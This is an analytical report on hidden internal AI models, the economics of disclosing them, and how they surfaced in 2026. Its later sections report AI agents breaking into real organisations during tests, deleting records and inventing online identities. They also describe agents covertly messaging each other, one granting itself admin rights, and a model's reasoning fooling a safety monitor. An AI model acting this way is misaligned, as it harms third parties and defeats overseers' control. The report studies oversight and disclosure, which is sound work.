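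There is less evidence about Google and Meta. In the first half of 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without people knowing. This finding does not establish whether the internal models at Google and Meta were stronger than the ones those companies were selling at the time, or by how much.

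No Chinese company was among METR's four. Public scores are a poor substitute, although people often use them to judge how far behind Chinese developers are. Kimi K2.7 Code, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in June 2026, scored 150.07 on Epoch AI's index, about what GPT-5 had scored ten months earlier. The gap had narrowed by December, when a newer Kimi model was about three months behind the best closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Both comparisons are between public models, and Moonshot may or may not have a much stronger model that it hasn't released.

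Even for Anthropic, outsiders have only partial evidence. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's unreleased models during its autumn assessment, as Lorica points out, and much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Those tasks might not reveal a gap in messier work, such as choosing which research idea to pursue.

### Does competition keep the gap short?

An unreleased model earns no money from customers, and it loses value whenever a rival releases something better. By this argument, companies in a close race cannot afford to hold back their best models for long.

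Epoch's public index gives the argument some support. Between August 2025 and June 2026, models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic broke the index's record seven times, starting with the one GPT-5 had set. On average, a record lasted 44 days and the next model beat it by 1.8 points. If those points are roughly comparable with Anthropic's, then by the time a company had kept a model like Model 2 unreleased for two months, a competitor would probably be selling one as good.

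Competition also helps people who cannot use a particular company's best model. On 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to a few partners, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored within a point of the Fable 5 model that Anthropic launched in June. Anthropic's employees were therefore less far ahead of the public than a comparison with Anthropic's own products would suggest. This is of limited help in policing red lines, because regulators could learn from GPT-5.5 Pro roughly what a leading company was able to build, but not what Anthropic was doing with Mythos Preview.

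A serious weakness of the argument is that a company only has to beat its competitors' public models to win customers, and it may be able to do that with its second-best model. Competition pushes companies to release a strong model every few weeks, but not necessarily their strongest. If Sottiaux was right about Astra, competition can even be a reason to wait, since exclusive use of a model helps a company build its next products faster.

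Companies have also held back strong models while competing with each other. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its cyber capabilities, and OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. According to Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*), some employees at both companies fear that unreleased models are too unsafe to release at all. As the strongest models become more dangerous, safety will more often outweigh the commercial reasons to launch them.

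Even if competition keeps the release delay constant, faster progress widens the gap in capability. In six weeks, a company improving at 15 points a year gains 1.7 points, while one improving at 28.5 points a year gains 3.3. The public could therefore end up nearly twice as far behind without any visible change in the launch schedule.

Two recent proposals would be largely unnecessary if competition already made companies release their models promptly. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, wants companies to use only publicly released models for their internal research and development. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model should help build its successor until it has been available to the public for at least 90 days. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, so either rule would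 have forced the company to change its practice.

### Which models should count?

Mythos Preview and Model 2 were unreleased for different reasons. Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview thoroughly, given it to outside testers, including government organisations, and published a long account of its abilities. It could have sold the model but decided not to. Model 2 was an experiment that the company never meant to sell. The same risk report described another internal model, Model 1, which was about as capable as the Mythos models. Anthropic did not expect to use Model 1 widely even inside the company.

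An estimate of what the public will be able to buy next should leave such experiments out. Without them, Anthropic's gap fell close to zero when it launched Fable 5, except in the fields that the safeguards block. But for most red lines it matters whether a company uses a model, and Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily. Including Model 2 puts the gap in July 2026 at about a month. An experimental version that a few researchers tried for an afternoon matters much less, unless the red line is about what a model is able to do.

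The gap also changes with every launch. It was wide in the spring, when Mythos Preview was about eight points above Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's published graph, and it narrowed sharply in June. Brinton averaged the daily gap using METR's chart of Anthropic's models, which dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. The average was about 5 points from late February to late September 2026. Allowing for the weeks when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 raised it to 5.4, and another way of counting lowered it to 4.5.

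| Anthropic's lead over its own public models | Index points | Months at 15 points a year | Months at 28.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 over Fable 5, July 2026, treating Fable 5 as equal to Mythos 5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Average, late February to late September 2026 | 4.5 to 5.4 | 3.6 to 4.3 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6, spring 2026 | about 8 | about 6.4 | about 3.4 |

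At the older rate of progress, Anthropic's internal models were one to six months ahead of its public ones, and about four months ahead on average. The faster rate roughly halves each figure. Seven months is a reasonable upper estimate for cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead.

These figures may soon be out of date. Anthropic's next releases after the risk report, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, matched or beat Mythos 5 on the company's cybersecurity tests, but that comparison does not show whether they had caught up with Model 2. Brinton's period ends with the arrival of another internal model, Model 4. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at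 least six weeks, which should slow internal progress for a while. But smaller-scale research continues, and if it keeps improving the models employees use, the gap will widen while the pause on releases lasts.

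## When does a developer gain by announcing an unreleased model, and when by staying silent?

A company that has paused its releases can still talk about the models it keeps inside. Economists have a well-known argument that a company with good news hurts itself by keeping it quiet, so a developer may gain from announcing a model that nobody can buy, even though the announcement brings in no sales. If developers gained nothing from such announcements, red lines that rely on them would fail for every unreleased model.

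### Why silence should unravel

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose employers cannot see the grades, but any student can show them a certificate. If only students above 3.8 did so, employers would assume that a silent student had the average of the rest, 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better to show their certificates. Once they had, the average of the silent students would fall to 2.45 and more would come forward, until only students at 2.0 had no reason to.

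If AI developers behaved like these students, any company with a strong unreleased model would announce it, to stop investors and recruits from assuming it had nothing. A regulator could then safely ignore the silent companies, because their unreleased models would be weak.

The argument that silence cannot last assumes that outsiders can trust an announcement, that making one costs nothing, that outsiders know the company has something to announce, and that the company wants them to value it as highly as possible. Later economists dropped some of these assumptions and found that silence could last.

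### Costs and ignorance

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as the fee of an auditor who vouches for the figures. Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, works out the result for a company whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range. Let that value be the capability of the company's best model, on a scale from 0 to 100, and let an announcement cost 10. If every company below some level T stays silent, outsiders value a silent company at the average, T ÷ 2. A company exactly at T must do equally well either way, so

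T − 10 = T ÷ 2, which gives T = 20.

When announcing costs 10, companies above 20 announce and the rest stay silent. The threshold is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 it reaches 100 and no company announces.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back even information that would not affect future earnings, such as a forecast. His answer was that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information. A manager with bad news can then pass for one with no news. Suppose a share p of AI companies have not tested their models, and an untested model is worth 50 on average. Companies that have tested theirs announce any result above a threshold T, where

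p × (50 − T) = (1 − p) × T² ÷ 200.

T is about 41 if half the companies have untested models, but only about 31 if a fifth do, because a silent company then has fewer untested companies to hide among. This kind of doubt is common in AI, since a company with no secret model can't prove that it has none.

In both models, the companies that stay silent are the weaker ones. Their silence would hardly worry a regulator, who is mostly concerned about the strongest companies.

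### When the strongest hide among the weakest

In Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, the company faces an opponent, such as a competitor, who harms it upon learning that it is strong enough. For an AI developer, the opponent could also be a government. Suppose that announcing a capability above 80 brings a penalty of 60, and announcing a lower one brings no penalty. A company at 90 would be worth only 30 after an announcement, so it may prefer to stay silent and be valued like the average silent company.

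Weak companies also stay silent, up to some level d. The silent are therefore the companies between 0 and d, which average d ÷ 2, and those between 80 and 100, which average 90. A company exactly at d must do equally well either way, so the average of all the silent companies has to equal d:

(d × d/2 + 20 × 90) ÷ (d + 20) = d

This simplifies to d² + 40d − 3600 = 0, and d comes to about 43.

| Capability | Value if the company announces | Value if it stays silent | What it does |
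|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 43 | Stays silent |
| 60 | 60 | 43 | Announces |
| 90 | 90 − 60 = 30 | 43 | Stays silent |
| 100 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 43 | Stays silent |

About 63% of companies stay silent, and almost a third of them have a capability above 80. Outsiders who value a silent company at 43 are right on average, but they cannot tell whether its model is among the weakest or the strongest.

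A modest reduction in the penalty can upset this outcome and make a large difference to how much outsiders learn. With a penalty of 50, a company at 100 would be worth 50 after an announcement, more than the 43 it would be worth if it stayed silent, so it would announce. So would every other company above 93. The average value of the silent companies would then drop to 37, which would lead companies above 87 to announce too. After another round, no strong company would have a reason to stay silent.

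The outcome also depends on what outsiders expect. Even with a penalty of 60, Suijs notes, there is a second stable outcome in which everyone discloses. If outsiders took silence as a sign of the worst possible model, worth 0, a company at 100 would rather announce and be worth 40. But companies as a group are better off when the strongest stay silent, and would choose that outcome if they could. Nobody then incurs the penalty, and the average company is worth 50. When everyone discloses, a fifth of companies lose 60 each and the average falls to 38.

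The example assumes that capability is a single number, that all levels are equally likely and that outsiders know this. It also assumes that announcements are true and complete, that everyone knows where the penalty starts, and that a company cares only about how outsiders value it today. Several of these assumptions are false for AI developers. Most importantly, a model has many abilities, and a company can announce one without mentioning the others.

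### What a developer loses by telling

Some of the disadvantages to a developer come from announcing a model, and others arise only if people can use it. These are easily confused, but a red line that relies on announcements doesn't require the developer to release the model.

Competitors can learn from an announcement even without access to the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that they could find out about a new training run well before the release, or copy a use of AI they had not thought of. If they learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal work, they might feel compelled to speed up their own research. The paper still favours disclosure, and argues that developers can avoid most of these problems by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators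 or auditors in confidence. That would protect the companies, but the public would still depend on regulators and auditors who could not share those details.

Smith distinguishes good news that also helps a company's competitors, such as strong demand for a product they all sell, from good news that hurts them, such as a technical advance they cannot match. A company has reason to hide the first kind and announce the second. News of AI progress often both helps and hurts competitors. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* models such a case, in which a rival that hears of an innovation is discouraged by the company's strength but can also copy part of what it hears. Whether the company gains by announcing the innovation depends on how much the rival can copy.

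Copying a model itself normally requires access to it. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which it can't do if the model has only been announced. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues for releasing models sooner, but concedes that rivals' use of a released model, for distillation or for their own research, is plausibly the biggest drawback of release.

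An announcement might also hurt sales of the current product, if customers decide to wait for the better one. This is a real danger for a manufacturer with a lot of unsold stock. The risk is probably small for AI companies, because most of their customers pay by the month or by usage and can switch to the new model the day it is released. A business about to sign a long contract has more reason to wait.

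| Cost to the developer | Does announcing the model bring it? | Does giving the public access bring it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals learn what is possible and speed up | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals distil the model or use it in their research | No | Yes |
| Customers put off buying the current product | Yes, if they expect a release | No |
| Outsiders find weaknesses in the safeguards | Rarely | Yes |
| The government restricts the model | Sometimes | Sometimes |

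### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government penalised Anthropic with almost no warning. On 12 June, three days after the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

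According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could perform the same tasks and that defenders routinely did them. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

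Lawyers disputed whether the department had the power to do this. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that someone who queries Fable 5 over the internet never sees its code or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so giving them access hardly counts as releasing the technology. According to the essay, the government would probably respond that distillation makes access effectively a release. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts.

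The Fable 5 episode is better evidence of the risks of releasing a model than of announcing one. The trouble began when outsiders found a weakness by using the model. If Anthropic had announced Fable 5 but kept it internal, Amazon's researchers could not have tested it.

But announcements can also bring regulation. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, traces President Trump's June executive order on AI to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview, which described the model's hacking ability. In the think tank's view, the June export controls then turned the order's voluntary arrangements into a de facto licensing system. That system also applied to Anthropic's competitors, so one company's announcement can create burdens for all of them.

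Keeping a model internal would not have protected Anthropic from the order, because the order also covered foreign employees. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the order may have delayed internal as well as public use. A government can restrict an internal model only if it knows the model exists, so a developer who expects such orders has a reason to keep even an internal model secret.

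The lack of a clear standard probably matters as much as the penalty. In the worked example, companies between 43 and 80 announce their models because they know they are safe from the penalty. If they feared that the penalty might start at 60, only those between about 49 and 60 would announce. The share of companies that announce would fall from 37% to 11%, even though their models would be the same. A government that wants companies to announce strong models would do well to make clear in advance how it will respond.

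After June, Anthropic disclosed Model 2 within two months, even though it was stronger than the models the government had made it withdraw. Simple disclosure theory does not easily explain this. Smith observes that managers in ordinary companies publish bad news much more often than the theory predicts. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue them for hiding something. Anthropic presents itself as open about danger, so it would be hurt more if caught hiding something than a developer that never made such promises. Its conduct is therefore weak evidence of what other companies would do.

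### What a developer gains by keeping a model

An internal model is most attractive to an AI company because it can do the work of AI researchers, the company's scarcest and most expensive employees. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) describes a company that goes from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Such a company might earn little by selling access to the model compared with what it could achieve by using it. If the first company to reach some level of AI takes most of the market, a developer also has reason to keep its best tools from competitors until it has won.

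In 2025 the gains from using an unreleased model internally were mostly a forecast, but some can now be measured. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average. Anthropic later estimated that its research as a whole had not quite doubled in speed. Kwon and Casper (2026) call such advantages "too valuable to forego" in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

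These are good reasons not to sell a model, but not to hide it. Employees can use a model just as well after the company announces it. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a system that writes software tests, only on its own platforms, Instagram and Facebook, but its engineers still published a paper on it. The paper gave away little that would help a competitor and brought the engineers professional credit.

A developer can also miss out on recognition by staying silent. Stix and colleagues cite a journalist's report in which an Anthropic employee recalled that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and became famous. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew about its model during those months.

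### Olympiad medals and proofs

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems. It said it did not plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. OpenAI presumably expected to benefit from advertising a model it had not released.

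Such announcements became more frequent and much more impressive in 2026. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), posted on 10 August, described how a staff member had asked an "unreleased research version of Claude" to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, made in 1859, is that all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. It has deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the points lie on the line. Claude raised that figure to 67.2%, but did not prove the hypothesis.

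In September OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mills reports that Alpöge too used an unreleased model, a research version of Claude. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026), the method also settles a broader version of the hypothesis.

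The announcement was partly a personal decision. Alpöge had messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the Sunday before to ask about making the result public, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). He published it the day after the company's record stock market debut. He called the timing "horrible" but wrote, "I just could not live if I waited even longer". Much like He Jiankui, he had done something his field would long remember, and he wanted people in it to know. A company may decide that it gains by staying silent, but it also has to keep its scientists happy, and their careers depend on recognition. Even so, Anthropic's shares began trading while the greatest achievement of one of its models was still private.

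Proofs suit a secretive company well. They show competitors and recruits that the company is far ahead, but they don't explain how to train a model, so rivals can copy very little. They also make an announcement credible to outsiders. Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the code runs to millions of lines and the proof to more than 250,000 pages. Outsiders can establish that the theorem is true without having access to Claude or trusting Anthropic.

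But Lean checks only the theorem. It cannot establish how much of the work Claude did, how many attempts failed or how much computing power the successful one used. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved, so Claude must have contributed a great deal. But Nestor Guillen, a visiting professor at New York University, thought that the exchange Alpöge described showed AI working "more like a tool". Anyone enforcing the red line on self-improvement would need to know exactly how such work was divided between the person and the model.

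A proof also shows only that a model had an ability by a certain day. The model may have had it for months before anyone asked. Each announcement gave little warning of the next. In August Anthropic wrote that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof came fifteen weeks later.

The most serious omission is everything except mathematics. Proving a theorem crosses none of the red lines that scientists have proposed, and no government is likely to punish a company for it. In the terms of the worked example, the company is announcing an ability that carries no penalty. But the same model may also be very good at breaking into computers or designing its successor. People familiar with the internal debates told Mills that recent models had advanced in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research together, and that this made them difficult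 to contain in internal tests. If so, a famous proof is a fair sign that the model that produced it also has dangerous abilities, though it does not show which ones or how strong they are.

Companies sometimes announce that a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, because it could hardly have recruited partners to repair their own software without describing the danger. A company that meant to use such a model only internally would not have needed to recruit partners, so it would have lacked this reason to announce the ability.

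### Developers with nothing to sell

Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Its stated aim at the start was "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Stix and colleagues infer that any systems it built before superintelligence would probably stay inside the company, including any that others might consider as intelligent as humans. A developer that kept to this plan would have no launches, customers or price list.

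The company would still need money and staff, and the argument about unravelling applies to investors and recruits as much as to customers. But it can satisfy them in private. It can show a model to a dozen investors who have signed confidentiality agreements, and they will infer that any company that refuses to do the same has less to show. Silence would then unravel among the investors while the public learned nothing. In its first months Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion without a product, largely on its founders' reputations, so it did not need a public demonstration.

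A founding plan is weak evidence of what a company will do later, because a company that runs short of computing power may decide to sell something after all. The more important change may come from companies that already have products. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Some see a solution in selling business or science products that use such a model without giving outsiders the model itself. Companies that did this would keep their customers and publicity, but the public would know only what they chose to advertise about their strongest models.

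### What survives of the claim

Developers can gain by advertising internal systems, as the Olympiad result and the proofs show. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so repeatedly, gaining prestige while keeping exclusive use of the models.

Developers gain by announcing results that people will admire and rivals cannot copy, but they gain much less by announcing a capability that a red line prohibits. If a company announced that its model had begun to build its own successor without human approval, it would show competitors how far ahead it was and invite the government to intervene. It could get most of the same prestige by publishing another mathematical proof. Regulators should therefore treat a spectacular result from an unreleased model as a reason to ask what else the model can do. They should not be reassured by a developer's silence, since the developer may have nothing to report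 or may be hiding what its model can do.

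## How have unreleased models come to light without a planned announcement?

Developers cannot always keep information about unreleased models secret. In 2026 the public learned of several such models, or of what they had done, because a company misfiled a document, models under test broke into other organisations' computers, and employees talked to a reporter. The break-ins crossed the World Economic Forum's proposed red line on unauthorised break-ins. How long they took to become public gives some idea of how such a red line would work when the developer does not plan to announce a breach.

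### A draft announcement that anyone could read

Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos Preview for 30 days when outsiders learned that it existed. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that the company had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had found the material, which included close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic's publishing software made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed a setting. The company closed the store after Fortune, Nolan's magazine, told it about the leak. It blamed "human error" and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

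The draft revealed much of what a regulator would want to know. It described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to offer it first to organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic announced much the same on 7 April, twelve days later. The public learned only then that employees had been using the model since February.

This kind of leak is most likely when a company is preparing to publish. The draft already had headings and a publication date, so the mistake revealed a planned announcement early. He Jiankui's registry entry exposed him in a similar way. A company that intends to keep a model internal doesn't write a launch post for it. But the store also held a few private documents, so an internal memo could leak the same way.

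### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found an intruder in its systems in the week of 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to AI agents. The agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company's AI tools flagged the intrusion and helped staff reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events.

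But Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. It suggested that someone might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. It did not mention the possibility that the agents belonged to a leading AI company testing its own models.

On 19 July an alert about activity in OpenAI's own network led its staff to the agents, and the next day they made the connection to Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models had broken in while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fortune (2026) described as the company's most powerful public model. OpenAI called the other "an even more capable pre-release model", which made it sound like a future product. A week later the company clarified that this model was an internal research prototype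 that it had never intended to release and had now deactivated.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to the prototype, which it calls Internal Model 1. OpenAI described the model as highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. That description leaves open how far ahead of the public models it was. Disclosure was slow at first. On 29 July, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's short one. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation.

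These later accounts showed that the problems started long before the intrusion. On 12 May, without permission, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs left a message for other agents inside the company's network. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. Security staff opened an incident the next day, but the people leading the response did not know what the messages meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another internal model, from the same family as Astra, gave itself administrator rights in a separate test.

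The public learned of the break-in five days after it began, and of OpenAI's part in it after ten. OpenAI researchers first talked about the agents' messages inside the company on 5 August, and Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had exchanged them without the company's knowledge. OpenAI's August account came 106 days after the first message and revealed that one team had seen some of this activity in May. Both kinds of misbehaviour came from the same group of OpenAI research models, but the kind with no outside victim took roughly ten times as long to come out, and it came out because investigators were trying to explain the break-in.

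### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that checks AI models for hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test computers were mistakenly connected to the internet.

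In the case with the most serious effects, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and got into a database of real records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside computers within about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

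None of the three organisations had detected anything before Anthropic contacted them, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The Mythos 5 case left public traces, because the software repository's own security system found the package and removed it. The removal protected other users, but nobody traced the package to Anthropic.

Anthropic's search also missed a January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August, in a batch of records the search had overlooked, while they were assembling records for METR to examine. Anthropic disclosed this fourth incident on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened. The company might have found the attack eventually, but it found it in August because it had agreed to show its records to an outsider.

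In the September post, Anthropic also changed its explanation of the break-ins. When it disclosed them in July, it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, since Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It added that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records. Anthropic has published a transcript of the Mythos 5 case but has not named the victims.

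Meta and Google had also used Irregular, and in both cases the press had the story first. After The Information obtained the story about Meta, the company confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In a statement to CNN, Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Meta did not say which version of its model was involved, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July (SiliconANGLE, *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test*, 2026). Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations in a letter about the incident in August.

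Google's case took longer to come out. A Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and Irregular informed Google in late July. The public learned of the break-ins in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them and Google confirmed them, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Google said that the model had stopped each time it identified a target as real, that no damage was done and that the companies had been notified. It did not name the companies or the version of Gemini.

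The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had felt the break-ins did not require public disclosure. This view is defensible in ordinary computer security, where the victims are the people who need to act. It does not suit a red line, because regulators cannot respond to a prohibited act they never hear about. Companies that learn privately of a break-in also have little reason to reveal that their own systems were weak.

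### How long discovery took

The table includes one case from outside the industry for comparison. In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent using Mythos 5 invented several online identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within an hour.

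| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the public learned | Delay in days | Was the model unreleased at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview leak | Internal use from 24 February | Two security researchers found the draft | 26 March | 30 | Yes |
| Messages between agents at OpenAI | From 12 May | An OpenAI team, in late May | 5 August in outline, 26 August in detail | 85 to 106 | Yes, these were research models in training |
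| Hugging Face intrusion | From 11 July | Hugging Face | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | 5 and 10 | Internal Model 1 was, but GPT-5.6 Sol was public |
| First three Anthropic cases | From April | Anthropic, in late July | 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest | Yes, going by Anthropic's description of the tests |
| Fourth Anthropic case | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September | 221 to 251 | Yes |
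| Meta case | Not established | Not established | 5 August | Unknown | Unclear |
| Google case | May | Irregular told Google in late July | 18 September | 110 to 140 | Unclear |
| AISI case | From 25 July | AISI's security staff | 4 August | 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol was public and Mythos 5 was in limited release |
| Employees' accounts in Axios | No single date | Employees | 24 November | Cannot be calculated | Yes |

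Where only the month of an event is public, the range allows for any day in that month. The short delays occurred at Hugging Face and AISI, where somebody was monitoring the affected systems. When the discovery depended on reviewing old records, the public waited at least three months.

Anthropic says all four of its incidents happened in tests that it regularly runs before release. This is clearest for the January case, because Opus 4.6 came out in February. By the time Anthropic disclosed the incidents, however, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were already on sale, and the public could use Mythos 5 in its safeguarded form, Fable 5. The only model that the disclosure newly revealed was the research model, which Anthropic later described as roughly equal to Mythos 5. That description would also fit Model 1 in Anthropic's August risk report.

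Most of the test incidents therefore revealed what a model had done before its release, rather than the existence of a secret model. Internal Model 1 and Anthropic's research model are the clearest exceptions. If a red line prohibited building a certain kind of model, break-ins would have exposed very few of the models a regulator might have wanted to examine.

### Breaches that would have stayed hidden

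Break-ins are easier to discover than most other breaches an unreleased model could commit, because they leave traces on computers that the developer does not control. A model that designs its successor without human approval can do so without touching anyone else's systems, which leaves no victim to report it. Outsiders learned of Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

Even when a model attacks an organisation, the victim can't be relied on to detect and disclose it. Models from the four companies broke into at least eight organisations in these cases, and Hugging Face is the only one known to have both detected the attack on its own and told the public. It is a technology company with its own AI-based monitoring, which most organisations lack.

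The cases are also linked. Hugging Face's discovery and OpenAI's admission led to Anthropic's search. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular told Google about the May break-ins around the same time, probably because it had started checking the tests it ran for other clients. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have caught its agents, because the alert of 19 July came from OpenAI's own network. But the Anthropic and Google cases had already gone unnoticed for months, and perhaps nobody would have looked for them without a scandal elsewhere.

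No one can count undiscovered cases, but a second search can indicate how many the first one missed. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

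This is reassuring about Anthropic's own records, but four cases are too few to establish how reliable the search was. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The staff who designed the wider search already knew what the four cases looked like. And because the search selected transcripts for signs of internet access, it was not designed to find a model that misbehaved entirely within Anthropic's network.

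Another problem with using Claude as the reviewer is that a model may convince it, as well as itself, that an attack is harmless. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, one type would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also says that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests were over.

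Developers that look harder for incidents will find more of them, so the number of disclosures is a poor way to compare developers. Until 18 September, Google was one of the few leading AI companies that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). By then, it had known about a lapse of its own for about seven weeks. A company that never searched its transcripts, or did not keep them, could appear safe indefinitely.

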